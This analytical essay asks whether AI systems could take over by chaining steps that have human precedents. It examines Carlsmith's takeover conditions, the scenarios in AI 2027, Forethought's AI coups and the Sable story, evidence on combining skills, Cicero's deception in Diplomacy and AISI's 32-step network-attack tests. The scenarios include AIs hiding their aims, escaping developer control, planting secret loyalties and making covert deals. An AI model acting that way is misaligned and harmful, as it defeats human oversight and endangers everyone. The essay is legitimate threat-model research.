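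So most new inventions since the late nineteenth century seem to be recombinations, which supports the idea that something can be new as a whole without having new parts. But this result again depends on description, because an invention counts as having a new part only if an examiner decides that it needs a new code. The patent records also leave out combinations that inventors tried and gave up on, which is the same selection on success that distorts histories of coups. An inventor joining the parts of a pedal also meets no resistance from them, unlike someone seizing power, whose opponents try to stop the plan.

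An agent who can carry out each step of a seizure of power separately may also fail to combine them, because the steps may need the same resources and each one changes the situation in which the agent takes the next. When Cortés went to fight Narváez, for example, he left fewer men to hold the capital.

Premise 2 of the sceptical argument, that a model's habits cover only situations resembling its training data, can therefore apply even when every step is familiar. A model may have read a hundred accounts of someone winning over a garrison, but none in which the person had just seized a bank. Whether this situation is similar enough to those accounts depends on whether seizing the bank changes what the garrison will do.

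### How the odds multiply

A plan with the right steps in the right order can still fail if one step goes wrong. If each of *n* steps works with probability *p*, and success at one doesn't affect the others, the whole chain works with probability *p*<sup>*n*</sup>. With ten steps at 90 per cent each, the chance that the whole chain works is 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35 per cent.

Now suppose the agent can try each step a second time, with the same chance of success. The step fails only if both tries fail, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent. Each step now works 99 per cent of the time, and the whole chain about 90 per cent.

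| Chance that one try at a step works | Ten steps, no retries | Ten steps, one retry at each |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 6% |
| 80% | 11% | 66% |
| 90% | 35% | 90% |
| 95% | 60% | 98% |
| 99% | 90% | 99.9% |

At 90 per cent a step, a single retry is worth as much as cutting the failure rate of every step to a tenth.

But many of the most important steps, such as the final move in a coup, cannot be retried. A failed deception reveals what the deceiver wanted, so if Omichund had noticed the forged signature on the red treaty, Clive could not have shown him another one. Some opportunities also arise only once, such as Pizarro's chance to ambush Atahualpa at their first meeting.

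Even when a second try is possible, it is often less likely to work than the first, because the target is on guard. If a retry works only half the time, each step in the example works 95 per cent of the time and the whole chain about 60 per cent. The agent may do better with a different approach, as Ellison did when he added a lawsuit and a threatened proxy fight to his offer for Warner.

A single risky step with no retry can matter more than all the others together. Suppose that nine steps each work 99 per cent of the time and the tenth, taking the capital, works half the time. The chain then succeeds about 46 per cent of the time, and making the other nine steps perfect would raise this only to 50 per cent. Coup plotters seem to be in roughly this position, since they can prepare for months but the outcome depends on one night.

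Multiplying can also make a long plan look worse than it is, because steps do not succeed or fail independently. Suppose the government is weak in half of all cases, so that each step works 99 per cent of the time, and strong in the other half, so that each works 81 per cent of the time. The average is still 90 per cent, but the chain succeeds about 51 per cent of the time instead of 35. Many of Cortés's steps were probably linked in this way, since the resentment against the Mexica that brought him allies also brought him porters and food. We therefore can't calculate the odds of a real seizure of power by guessing a percentage for each step and multiplying.

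### The people in the record could think ahead

Even if every step had good odds, the historical reply would still have its largest gap, which is that Cortés, Clive and Evren could imagine what would happen if they did something else. They took familiar steps, but their success can't show that such steps are enough for an agent without that ability.

Adding failed attempts to the record doesn't solve this problem, because de Soto and the Turkish plotters of 2016 could also think ahead, even if they did it badly. Because everyone in the record could think ahead, we can't use it to find out whether seizing power requires that ability.

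Barnett and Gillen (2024), in *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes*, argue that some tasks require an agent to work things out as it goes. They wrote the report at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, though the views are their own. They consider scientific work on the scale of the Manhattan Project or a cure for cancer, where people can describe the outcome they want but not the actions that would achieve it. Very few sequences of actions succeed, and the obstacles are varied and often unlike anything the researcher has met before.

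They argue that an AI system could not have memorised a strategy for every obstacle, because there could be arbitrarily many obstacles. It would have to work out a strategy after meeting the obstacle. Opponents make this harder by looking for the strategies the system has least experience with.

They were writing about science, but their point fits seizures of power rather well. A chain of steps lists what the actor did and tends to leave out what he had to respond to. A plan that Cortés or Clive wrote beforehand would not have included obstacles such as Narváez's arrival or the threat from Omichund, a supposed accomplice who asked for £300,000. Knowing the familiar steps does not tell someone how to deal with such obstacles.

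Barnett and Gillen expect that AI systems able to do such scientific work would probably pursue goals that nobody intended, with catastrophic results. In effect, they accept something like premise 3, that an unfamiliar plan requires counterfactual simulation, but expect premise 4, that language models lack it, to become false of future AI systems. In January 2024 they thought that models such as GPT-4 could often pursue a goal when the task resembled their training data, but failed relatively often when they met new obstacles. Developers have replaced those models several times since. So their argument is a good reason to doubt that familiar steps are enough, but not to think that AI systems will go on lacking whatever else is needed.

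The best defence of the historical reply is that an agent may need only a little foresight at a time. It looks at its position, predicts the immediate result of each available move, takes the best one, sees what happens and starts again. If 20 moves are available at each step, it must compare 20 results to look one move ahead, 400 to look two ahead and 8,000 to look three ahead. The East India Company conquered Bengal in roughly this way, choosing one step at a time.

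This answer shows that premise 3 is ambiguous. If it means that an agent must simulate a whole unfamiliar plan before starting, the Company is a counterexample. If it means that the agent must foresee the next move or two, the historical cases mostly fit it. But then premise 4 must mean that language models can't foresee even the next move or two, which is much harder to defend than the claim that they can't simulate a whole conquest.

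An agent can also get some foresight from other people, as Luttwak's readers do from his handbook and DuPont did from its advisers. A model's training data may therefore contain the results of other people's foresight as well as the steps they took. But this foresight goes out of date, as Turkey's plotters found with their television broadcast.

Looking only a move or two ahead also has a serious weakness because it misses steps that set an agent back at first and help it only much later. An agent that took only steps with an immediate benefit would not have built Cortés's ships or prepared the other commanders as patiently as Evren did.

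It also relies on honest, timely feedback. Someone the agent is trying to deceive may see through the deception and pretend to be fooled. Feedback can't help at a step that allows no second try, so the agent needs the most foresight there. The Company had 67 years to recover from its lost war against the Mughals, but few actors get that long. Barnett and Gillen treat this kind of robustness as a matter of degree, and give the example of a walking robot that can recover from a gentle poke but not from a fall.

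### Whether the agent considers a takeover at all

An agent that could do all this would still not try to seize power if the idea never came up. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith includes "takeover-inclusive search" among his conditions, meaning that at least one of the plans the AI system considers has to involve taking over. The system also needs to be able to plan, to act on its planning in this case, and to keep to the plan long enough to carry it out. He points out that a language model could be able to plan well without using that ability to choose what it writes.

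When an agent's search leaves out takeover, the plan is often so bad that the agent would have rejected it anyway. Someone fetching a friend a coffee doesn't consider taking over the world to make sure of getting it, and would dismiss the idea if she did. In other cases, the agent would have chosen the plan if it had thought of it. Carlsmith's example is a sociopath who feels no guilt but never thinks of robbing his elderly neighbour, although it would be very profitable. The French villagers who never picketed may be a more innocent example.

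The historical record probably makes this condition easier to meet, because a model that learns the steps of a coup from a book also learns that people stage coups. A person could also add a takeover to the search by asking for one. Carlsmith suggests that developers might be able to remove takeover plans at this stage if they learned to edit or filter the plans an AI system considers.

A takeover plan that does enter the search still has to beat the alternatives. Carlsmith assumes that the AI system compares them by something like expected value, which means weighting each possible result by its probability. Let *S* be how much the system values a successful takeover, after allowing for anything it dislikes doing along the way. Let *F* be how much it values a failed attempt, *B* how much it values its best plan without a takeover, and *p* the chance that a takeover would succeed. It attempts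 the takeover if

*pS* + (1 − *p*)*F* > *B*, which is the same as *p* > (*B* − *F*) / (*S* − *F*).

If *S* is 100, *F* is 0 and *B* is 60, a takeover is worth attempting only if its chance of success is above 60 per cent. The system would then reject the ten-step chain that works 35 per cent of the time, but attempt the same chain if it could retry each step. If *B* were only 20, because the system got little of what it wanted by behaving well, it would attempt the chain with or without retries. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a plan's reliability affects whether anyone tries it as well as whether it works. This reasoning holds only if the system judges its chances correctly. A system that mistook 35 per cent for 90 would attempt takeovers that usually failed.

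In a later essay, Carlsmith says that existing AI agents already meet many of the conditions concerning agency and motivation. He is much less sure that their incentives would favour seizing power. He thinks the usual argument for that conclusion depends on imagining a system powerful enough to take over very easily and in many different ways. For such a system, neither the risk of failure nor a dislike of some particular method would matter much. A system that had to follow one difficult chain of steps would risk far more by trying.

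Under his framework, an AI system is trying to take over only if it chooses a plan partly because it predicts that the plan will help it take over. By that standard, most of the East India Company's men were not trying to take over India. They wanted a fort, an exemption from customs duties or the revenue of another district. Filtering takeover plans out of an agent's search would not necessarily stop it from taking over if it wanted things like these and kept getting them.

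## Which steps in published AI takeover scenarios have human precedents

Several writers have described in detail how a person might use AI to seize power, or how AI systems might seize it themselves. We can break these scenarios into steps, as with the conquest of Mexico, and ask of each step whether an earlier human case would help anyone perform it.

### Three scenarios

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) is about people who use AI to take over a country. Forethought is a research organisation that studies how to prepare for very advanced AI. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, who wrote the paper, think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI companies. They assume AI systems that outperform the best human experts at planning, hacking and weapons design, which no system came close to doing when they wrote.

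In one of their short stories, set in 2030, Nathan Reeves runs a US government project that has taken over all advanced AI research. He gradually replaces his researchers with AI systems that obey only him, and has them build a hidden loyalty to him into every system they design. The army runs security tests on its new drones and tanks and finds nothing wrong. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves orders robots to surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

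*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a longer story with two endings. (Kokotajlo also wrote the essay on the conquistadors.) In the story, an American company called OpenBrain automates most of its own research, which speeds up its progress tenfold. It produces Agent-4, which is a better researcher than any human but has goals the company did not intend. In the darker ending, OpenBrain finds signs of these goals but keeps using Agent-4 because it fears losing to China. Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4's goals, and the successor becomes a trusted adviser to the US government. It gains factories and robots through the arms race. It also makes a secret bargain with its Chinese counterpart, which both governments take for a peace treaty. Later, it kills nearly everyone. In the other ending, OpenBrain slows down and builds systems that it can check.

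The third scenario comes from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Its main character, according to SuperSummary's guide to the book, is Sable, an AI model that a company named Galvanic has just finished training. While working on mathematics problems, Sable realises that it could get more of what it wants by escaping Galvanic's control. It hides this, gets copies of itself out of the company, acquires money, and finds people to work for it. It then causes a pandemic that makes people depend on AI for treatment, and eventually the machines can manage without people.

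An AI system seizes power for itself in the Sable story and in the darker ending of *AI 2027*, while in Forethought's stories a person does. According to premise 4 of the sceptical argument, language models can't simulate counterfactuals, but Reeves can do that himself. Some of Forethought's routes to a coup mainly need machines that are obedient and good at fighting, so those routes would still be possible even if premise 4 were true.

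A human coup could also lead to an AI takeover. Forethought points out that a plotter might unknowingly rely on AI systems that only pretend to share his aims. His coup could succeed for a while, until the systems seized power from him. Mir Jafar was in a similar position after Plassey, when he became nawab with the help of the East India Company, which could remove him.

The scenario writers do not expect events to follow their stories exactly. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, one of the scenario's co-authors, says that vague claims are more likely to be true, but that a detailed story gives people specific hypotheses to examine, even if that story is unlikely. Yudkowsky and Soares go further in *Why did you pick this setup?*, a page on the website for their book If Anyone Builds It. They admit that any guess about the exact path is likely to be wrong,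 but argue that Sable has many routes to the same end.

Having many routes to power can greatly raise the chance of success. If an AI system has five independent routes, each with a 10 per cent chance of working, and can try them all, the chance that at least one works is 41 per cent (1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>). But Sable's routes are not independent, since nearly all of them require it to deceive Galvanic first. If that deception works only 20 per cent of the time, the routes that depend on it cannot have a combined chance above 20 per cent, however many there are. A failed attempt may also alert people and close the other routes.

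The argument is also hard to test because it offers many routes, so its authors can answer an objection to one by pointing to another. *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, an 80,000 Hours page accompanying a video version of the story, lists a critique called "Unfalsifiable stories of doom". Matthew Barnett, who also made the smallpox objection to Kokotajlo's essay, co-wrote that critique.

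### The steps compared

The table combines the main steps from the three scenarios. No single scenario includes them all.

| Step | Nearest human precedent | What has no precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Hide hostile aims while working for an institution | Coup plotters who carry on with their normal duties until the day | Many copies of one system keep the same secret and pass it on to systems they design |
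| Become an adviser rulers can't do without | Bussy at Hyderabad | One adviser works for nearly everyone in a government at once |
| Acquire money and helpers without revealing the plan | Porsche's hidden stake in Volkswagen | The employer has no body or legal identity |
| Choose and train successors | The Mamluks, slave soldiers who took over Egypt in 1250 | The trainer designs its successor's goals |
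| Get invited in during an emergency | The Manchu army, which a Chinese general let through the Great Wall in 1644 to help fight rebels | Very little |
| Make a secret deal with the other side's forces | Clive and Mir Jafar before Plassey | Machines make the deal, and neither government understands it |
| Convince officers that the coup has already succeeded | Radio announcements in Ghana | The claim comes from a system that officers already use for advice |
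| Use force without human soldiers | None | The whole step |
| Run an economy without human workers | None | The whole step |
| Rule the world, or kill everyone in it | None | The whole step |

The steps with the best precedents involve winning people's trust or exploiting their quarrels. Bussy's career shows that a ruler can't easily dismiss an adviser whose soldiers he needs to keep his throne. The Mamluks are a weaker precedent for training successors, because their history shows why controlling recruitment matters but not how to give a machine a particular goal.

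One of Forethought's stories adapts a tactic with a strong precedent, the false announcement. Most of an army uses the same AI system for strategic advice, and some senior officers hack into it. They use it to tell everyone at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. This might create common knowledge better than social media, which Singh had doubts about, because an officer who knows that his colleagues use the same system can guess what they have been told.

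The last three rows of the table are harder for the historical reply, because replacing human soldiers and workers would be a decisive new step. But the plotter does not have to invent this step, because companies and armies are already trying to build machines that can do people's work, for ordinary commercial and military reasons. If they succeed, a plotter can use the result, much as Clive used a fleet that Britain had sent to fight the French. We can't tell from the training data or the history of coups whether they will succeed, because that depends on engineering.

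### A coup without supporters

Forethought thinks advanced AI would make coups more likely through three risk factors.

Forethought describes a workforce of AI systems that are openly loyal to the person in charge. For example, a president might insist that military robots obey him because he is the commander-in-chief. If the designers train the robots to follow both the law and the president, but don't settle which comes first when they conflict, the robots may carry out an illegal order. In another example, a company trains the AI systems that do its engineering to follow any legal instruction. Its managers could then tell these systems to build a secret loyalty into the next model, since that might not be illegal.

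Secret loyalty is a separate risk factor. Governments have always had to worry about spies, but a human spy can't train thousands of colleagues to share his loyalty. A compromised AI system that designs other AI systems could pass its loyalty on to them, so the crucial step might happen inside a company years before an army buys any of these systems. Researchers have already trained "sleeper agents", models that hide their aims until they can act on them, though Forethought says that current deception of this kind is basic and easy to detect.

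The remaining risk factor is that a few people could have far better AI than everyone else. They might use it to hack into an army's robots or to design weapons without human staff who could report them. The conquistadors had a comparable advantage in steel and horses. But Pizarro needed other people to ride the horses, whereas an AI company's chief executive might control millions of AI workers without anyone's help.

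All the seizures of power described so far depended on willing people. Cortés had the Tlaxcalans, the East India Company had its sepoys, and Ellison needed Warner's shareholders to sell. With a loyal AI workforce, Kapp could have kept Berlin's trains running and its ministries open despite the strikes.

A coup without human supporters would therefore depart from precedent by leaving out a step, which would make it easier. The sceptical argument, however, treats a lack of precedent as a reason to expect failure. Forethought argues that stable democracies rarely have coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. A robot that obeys one person has no such loyalty, and its obedience doesn't depend on what other robots will do. The robots also wouldn't need to replace the whole army. Forethought notes that a few battalions have sometimes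 been enough when plotters could stop other forces from intervening.

I think this is right once the robots are in place. But many people would have to approve their deployment, so a coup would still need human cooperation, only in the years beforehand rather than on the night. In Forethought's stories, engineers ask for ethical limits but managers overrule them, and officials resign in protest but judges let the automation go ahead. The people who approve the robots do not have to support a coup, or even suspect one. When the emperor Farrukhsiyar granted the East India Company its trading privileges in 1717, he presumably did not expect it to take over Bengal.

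Machines would also have weaknesses that soldiers don't. They need electricity and spare parts, someone might hack them, and their makers can give them an off-switch. A ruler who replaced soldiers with machines would no longer have to worry about soldiers refusing his orders, but he would have to be sure that the machines would follow them. In the happier ending of *AI 2027*, China's AI systems sabotage their government's efforts to suppress protests, and a coup follows.

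Forethought's recommendations resemble the coup-proofing that Quinlivan studied. Forethought recommends that armies buy AI from several independent developers and that no single person command enough machines to stage a coup. It also wants developers to train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, and independent auditors to check the systems for secret loyalties. The rulers in Quinlivan's study divided their armed forces to protect themselves, but Forethought's measures would also have to restrain the ruler, who would have a strong incentive to remove them.

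### Slave soldiers and other comparisons

Conquistadors came from outside the societies they conquered, whereas people would build and train an AI system. Some writers have therefore looked for rulers who lost power to servants they had trained. The closest case is probably the Mamluks' seizure of power in medieval Egypt.

Muslim rulers had used slave soldiers, called Mamluks, since the ninth century, partly because they distrusted tribal allies. They bought boys from distant countries, converted them to Islam, and trained them for years. They then freed the soldiers and gave them land, but the land returned to the state when a soldier died, and his sons could not become Mamluks. These rules were meant to stop the Mamluks from building hereditary power.

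Sultan al-Salih Ayyub bought about a thousand of these boys and housed them together on an island in the Nile. He died in 1249 while his army was fighting a French crusade. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay published in January 2026, describes how his Mamluk officers then controlled the main army, the forts and the treasury. They used this control to influence the succession. The new sultan, Turanshah, threatened to remove senior Mamluks, and in May 1250 they murdered him. The Mamluks then ruled in the name of al-Salih's widow, later in the name of a child from the old dynasty, and finally in their own name. They governed Egypt until the Ottomans conquered it in 1517.

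This case supports the claim that years of training can produce loyalty that later breaks down. The Mamluks served al-Salih well but turned on his son when their own position was in danger. Once in power, they bought and trained their own replacements, which shows why control over training matters. But the Mamluks could think ahead, like everyone else in the historical record, so their coup is not evidence that a language model could plan one.

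The Mamluks also needed Egypt's people, because they lived on the taxes and crops that peasants produced. That gave them a reason to keep the country working, and Cairo became one of the richest cities in the medieval world. An AI system with enough robots might not need people for anything, so the prosperity of Mamluk Cairo is no reason to expect that people would do well under an AI government.

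*Precedents for the Unprecedented* collects dozens of other cases under thirteen kinds of risk. Several are about soldiers who turned on their employers. The Ottoman Janissaries were boys whom the state took from Christian families in the Balkans and raised as the sultan's slaves. They were loyal for generations, but later killed one sultan who tried to reform them and blocked another's modernisation of the army. Mahmud II destroyed the corps in 1826. Their history suggests that a manufactured army may not stay loyal to one man.

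One of the cases supports Forethought's argument instead. In 1802 Napoleon sent several thousand Polish soldiers to put down a slave revolt in what is now Haiti. Some of them saw that the rebels wanted the same freedom they wanted for Poland, and they deserted or changed sides, which an army of obedient machines would not do.

The essay also uses the example of OpenAI, whose board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. More than 90 per cent of the staff threatened to resign, and he returned within five days. The essay uses this to show that formal authority may give little power over someone an organisation depends on. The comparison with an AI system that has become too useful to switch off is fair, but Altman's return also depended on human supporters, so it is not a precedent for succeeding without them.

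When the essay appeared on LessWrong, one reader objected that it left out the many times when societies successfully defend themselves. For instance, most governments are not controlled by their own guards, and most companies serve their shareholders reasonably well. The reader wanted an argument that such defences would fail against AI. The author agreed that including successful defences would have strengthened the essay.

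The essay has the same bias towards successful cases as histories of coups, though some of its cases ended badly for the rebels. Carthage defeated its mercenaries in the third century BC. The Wagner Group, a Russian private army, marched towards Moscow in June 2023 but turned back within a day, and its leader died in a plane crash two months later. The essay is good evidence that armed servants sometimes turn on their masters, but it can't be used to estimate how often they do so or how often they win.

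### The last steps

Nobody has ever ruled the whole world or killed everyone in it. This lack of precedent matters only if such an outcome requires new steps, and it seems to require at least two.

The first is to leave no outsiders. All the human seizures of power described so far left people elsewhere who could intervene. Cortés had to worry about the governor of Cuba, and the British Empire, which at its height covered about a quarter of the world's land, still had rivals who could help its enemies. A world takeover would have to deal with every government at once, or with one after another while the rest watched. *AI 2027* avoids this problem by having the American and Chinese AI systems make a deal. Clive's deal with Mir Jafar is a precedent, though on a much smaller scale.

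The other new step is surviving without the conquered population. Conquerors have usually needed the people they conquered to grow food and pay taxes. The nearest exception may be the British settlement of Australia, which *Precedents for the Unprecedented* also mentions. The settlers wanted Aboriginal people's land far more than their labour, and they brought in their own workers. But they had a whole society in Britain to supply them. An AI system that killed everyone would have to maintain power stations, mines and chip factories itself, and we can't tell from any human case whether it could.

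The Sable story postpones this problem by having people do the work until robots can replace them. This order is sensible because each stage provides the means for the next, but the final handover remains untested. Defences could also block some of Sable's routes before the handover. *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, from If Anyone Builds It, suggests better internet security and a rule that laboratories check the DNA they make for known dangers, but adds that extra time would help only if people used it to change course.

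The plotters in Forethought's scenario need much less, since they only have to take over one country. They could keep its farmers and leave the rest of the world as it was. Their scenario therefore depends the least of the three on steps that nobody has taken.

### Stories in the training data

All three scenarios are public. *AI 2027* is free to read online, and the channel AI in Context has retold the Sable story in a 40-minute video. Later language models have very probably learned about the scenarios from their training data, which is another reason premise 1 is false if taken literally.

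But a step in a story works because the author decides it does. Galvanic fails to notice what Sable is doing because the plot requires it, whereas Omichund believed the red treaty because Clive had actually deceived him. The stories also would not help much as precedents because they mostly leave out the practical details. The Sable story relies on abilities that AI systems did not have when the book appeared. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains that the video changed some of these to make Sable more like existing models. In the book, for example, Sable reasons in lists of numbers instead of words.

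Stories could still matter by suggesting the idea of a takeover. A model that has read about Agent-4 is more likely to consider taking over, which was one of Carlsmith's conditions. A reader of *Precedents for the Unprecedented* had the same worry and asked whether people were just giving AI ideas.

That essay is also evidence of how well language models can supply historical precedents. Its author wrote it with a great deal of help from ChatGPT and Gemini, and said he couldn't have produced it without AI. So the models of the time could help find and explain dozens of relevant cases, but they could also repeat false ones. The essay says that Soviet factories met their targets by making a few enormous, useless nails, but another reader traced this to a 1954 cartoon in a satirical magazine. A plotter who relied on a model for precedents would have to check which of them had happened.

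### Baum's assessment in 2024

In *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models*, Baum (2024) listed six abilities that earlier writers thought an AI system might need for a takeover: improving its own intelligence, strategizing, manipulating people, hacking, developing new technology and being economically productive. He then looked for these abilities in existing models. He added a seventh characteristic, dangerous goals, because a system that could take over might not try to.

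His model of the risk is

*R* = *P*<sub>T</sub> × *P*<sub>K</sub>

where *P*<sub>T</sub> is the probability that an AI system could take over, which depends on the six abilities, and *P*<sub>K</sub> is the probability that it would do so with catastrophic results if it could. If *P*<sub>T</sub> were 2 per cent and *P*<sub>K</sub> were 50 per cent, for example, the risk would be 1 per cent. Baum did not put numbers on either. He also warned that the six abilities might be neither necessary nor sufficient.

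The human record suggests that some steps in published AI takeover scenarios are unnecessary for taking over a country. Clive, for example, did not invent a weapon or make himself more intelligent. But all the successful cases involved some strategizing and influence over other people, which Baum also inferred might be especially important.

Baum concluded that existing models had a low, perhaps very low, probability of being capable of takeover. Strategizing was their most obvious weakness. In one test he cites, researchers asked GPT-4 for a sentence that would still make sense with its words in reverse order. It offered "We need both to survive", which becomes "Survive to both need we". Baum thought the models were better at manipulating people, though they often made things up. They could help a person with hacking or scientific research, but he saw a large gap between helping and doing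 such work on their own initiative.

He thought some risk remained, because models might have abilities that nobody had noticed, or might be hiding them, and experts disagreed about how far the technology could go. So he recommended monitoring the abilities on his list and taking stronger measures if they improved.

Much of that improvement has since happened. Baum wrote that it would be a much bigger concern if language models did most of the leading research on language models. They do not yet, but they now write much of the code at the companies that build them. He thought a shortage of good text might hold back later models, but developers have found other ways to train them, such as setting them tasks. He also described language models as tools for human hackers, but AI agents have since broken into real companies' systems during tests without anyone telling them to.

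These changes make his low estimate out of date, but they do not show the right one. His list is still useful for deciding what to look for. He thought strategizing was the ability that mattered most, but he had to judge it largely from puzzles and planning tests, in which nobody was trying to stop the model.

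## What AI agents have done with known steps

There is now much better evidence than Baum had of how well language models strategize, including cases from 2026 in which AI agents acted against real people and companies. This evidence bears mostly on the claim that the chain is new although every step is familiar. If the chain's novelty is the obstacle, the ability that matters is composition, which means joining known skills or steps into a new combination.

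### Learning to join skills

Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Skill-Mix*, listed 101 language skills, such as using a metaphor or a red herring, and 100 uncommon topics, such as sewing and duelling. They asked a model to write a few sentences on a randomly chosen topic, using every skill in a randomly chosen set. With five skills there are about 7.9 billion possible requests, so a model's training data is unlikely to contain answers to most of them.

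In 2023, most language models struggled to combine three skills in a paragraph, but GPT-4 did reasonably well with five. Yu and colleagues estimated that at least a third of its correct five-skill answers combined skills and topic in a way that was absent from its training data. So a language model could already put familiar parts together in a new way. But a paragraph can include both a metaphor and a red herring without one interfering with the other, and the model had no opponent trying to make it fail.

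Mathematics is a harder test, because a solution often needs two methods to work together. *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to right answers. A small model practised two kinds of problem separately, then was given problems that needed both. For example, the model practised finding the highest common factor of two whole numbers and finding the roots of a polynomial, then had to find the highest common factor of two polynomials.

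Training greatly improved the model's accuracy on the separate skills, in one case by nearly 70 percentage points. On problems that combined skills, the gain was usually six points or less, though the two best pairs gained 7.5 and 15 points. The model did worst on problems where it had to drop the method it had practised and find another. Its accuracy on those often stayed at zero, and on one type it fell by 30 points.

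Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, got a more encouraging result by changing what the model practised. They taught it invented functions that alter a string of letters. For example, if one function reversed a word and another doubled its last letter, applying both in that order would turn "cat" into "tacc". Reinforcement learning on single functions did not teach the model to combine them. But after practising simple combinations, it could manage longer ones, and it could combine skills in a different task if it already knew them separately. Ordinary next-word training on the same data had none of these effects.

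Work from 2026 mostly supports the view that a model has to practise combining parts. *Composition-RL* (2026) found that training on two-part problems helped with three-part problems. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) concluded that models need to know the parts but must also meet them in combination. *Select and Improve* (2026), however, found that reinforcement learning on problems with three to five parts achieved nothing unless the model had already seen worked two-part examples, which the paper describes as in tension with Yuan's result. The results may differ because the practice problems differed in difficulty. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen successes, and a model that has never combined two parts will rarely solve a five-part problem by luck.

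*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of practice directly. One copy of a model practised single operations, such as inserting a number into a list. Another practised series of operations, each starting from the result of the last. The first copy improved at single operations but hardly at all at series, whereas the second improved at both. The gap was widest when the work split into branches that had to be brought together again. On those tasks, the first copy was nearly perfect at each operation, but its performance on the whole task soon fell to almost zero. A small trial in which models had to call several software tools produced the same pattern.

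They also prove a limit on how much skill at single steps can guarantee:

chance of failing the whole task ≤ *C* × *ε*

Here *ε* is the error rate on single steps during practice, and *C* measures how much more often the long task produces situations that were rare during practice. Suppose *ε* is 1 per cent and the task has ten steps. If the task produces the same mix of situations as the practice did, *C* is 10, and the chance of failure is at most 10 per cent. If one awkward situation made up 1 per cent of the practice but makes up 10 per cent of the steps in the real task, *C* rises to 100, and the limit becomes 100 per cent, which is uninformative. A model that always failed in the awkward situation and nowhere else would still have scored 99 per cent during practice.

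This is a more exact form of the worry about a garrison whose bank the agent has just seized. The experiments weaken the historical reply somewhat, because reading about every step may not teach a model to join them. But the experiments used small models, and developers now give their best agents a lot of practice at joining steps by training them on long tasks, though mostly in writing software.

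An engineer can also arrange the work so that the model never has to handle the whole unfamiliar task at once. A harness is the software around a model that decides what text it receives and what happens to its answers. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) tested one that keeps a long document outside the model in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*. The model writes short programs that split the document and pass the pieces to fresh copies of itself. After training only on short tasks, this system could handle tasks 2 to 64 times as long. It also transferred a method between subjects, for instance from sorting opinions on Twitter to finding errors in chatbot transcripts.

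This is very close to the historical reply, since the whole task is new and each piece is familiar. But in these tests the pieces were mostly passages to search, sort or label, and labelling one passage doesn't alter the next. In a conquest, one step can change the conditions for the next, as when Cortés left to deal with Narváez and the situation in the capital changed while he was away.

### Allies and lies in Diplomacy

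The board game Diplomacy comes closer to the social steps in a seizure of power. Seven players control the European powers of the early twentieth century. They negotiate in private, write their moves in secret and reveal them all at once. They do not have to keep their promises, so a player who needs an ally's help learns whether it is coming only when the moves are revealed, much as Clive learned only during the battle at Plassey.

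In 2022 Meta's program Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league. It scored more than twice the average score of its human opponents and ranked in the top 10 per cent of those who had played more than one game. Meta had tried to make it honest, but other researchers later found games in which it promised support to a player it was planning to attack.

Cicero's strategy, however, came from a separate planning program, which predicted what the other players would do and chose the moves. The language model only wrote messages to suit them. So Cicero shows that a machine can win allies and betray them, but its planning program supplied the counterfactual simulation that, according to premise 4, language models lack.

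The same kind of prediction can help the victim. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) describes a method that compares the moves a player promises with the moves Cicero predicts for that player. A mismatch is a sign that the offer may be a lie.

Language models without a separate planner did less well. In *SPIN-Bench* (2025), OpenAI's o1 ended up with much less territory when it could negotiate than when it could not. Some other models did slightly better with negotiation, and DeepSeek-R1's results did not change much. The models mostly proposed deals that benefited both sides, and their messages nearly always matched their stated aims. They often kept communicating in the same simple way even after another player betrayed them. *SPIN-Bench* concludes that the models had "only nascent social intelligence".

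*Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) tested 16 models in the full game, including negotiation. In the main comparison, each model played France 20 times against the same opponents. Even fairly small models could play through to a win, for about a dollar a game. The score measured how long a model survived and how much territory it held, with a bonus for winning early. We can't tell from such a score whether a model won because of its alliances or in spite of them. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) criticizes earlier studies for a similar gap, since they tended to report how games ended and say much less about the conversations.

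These results all come from models that developers have since replaced, so they are weak evidence of how well an agent from 2026 would negotiate. Diplomacy is also much simpler than the politics of Bengal in 1757. Every player can see the whole board, the rules define every possible move, and a player who trusts the wrong neighbour risks only losing the game.

### A 32-step attack on an undefended network

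The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced AI models. Many of its cyber security exercises test one skill at a time. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 73 per cent of the expert-level ones. No model could solve any of them a year earlier. AISI pointed out that a real attack requires linking dozens of steps, so it had built a simulated company network of about 20 machines. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

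The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that, in the first results, Mythos Preview completed the whole chain in 3 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 2 of 10. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. In 3 of 10 attempts, the newer Mythos Preview also completed a second simulated network, which no model had managed before.

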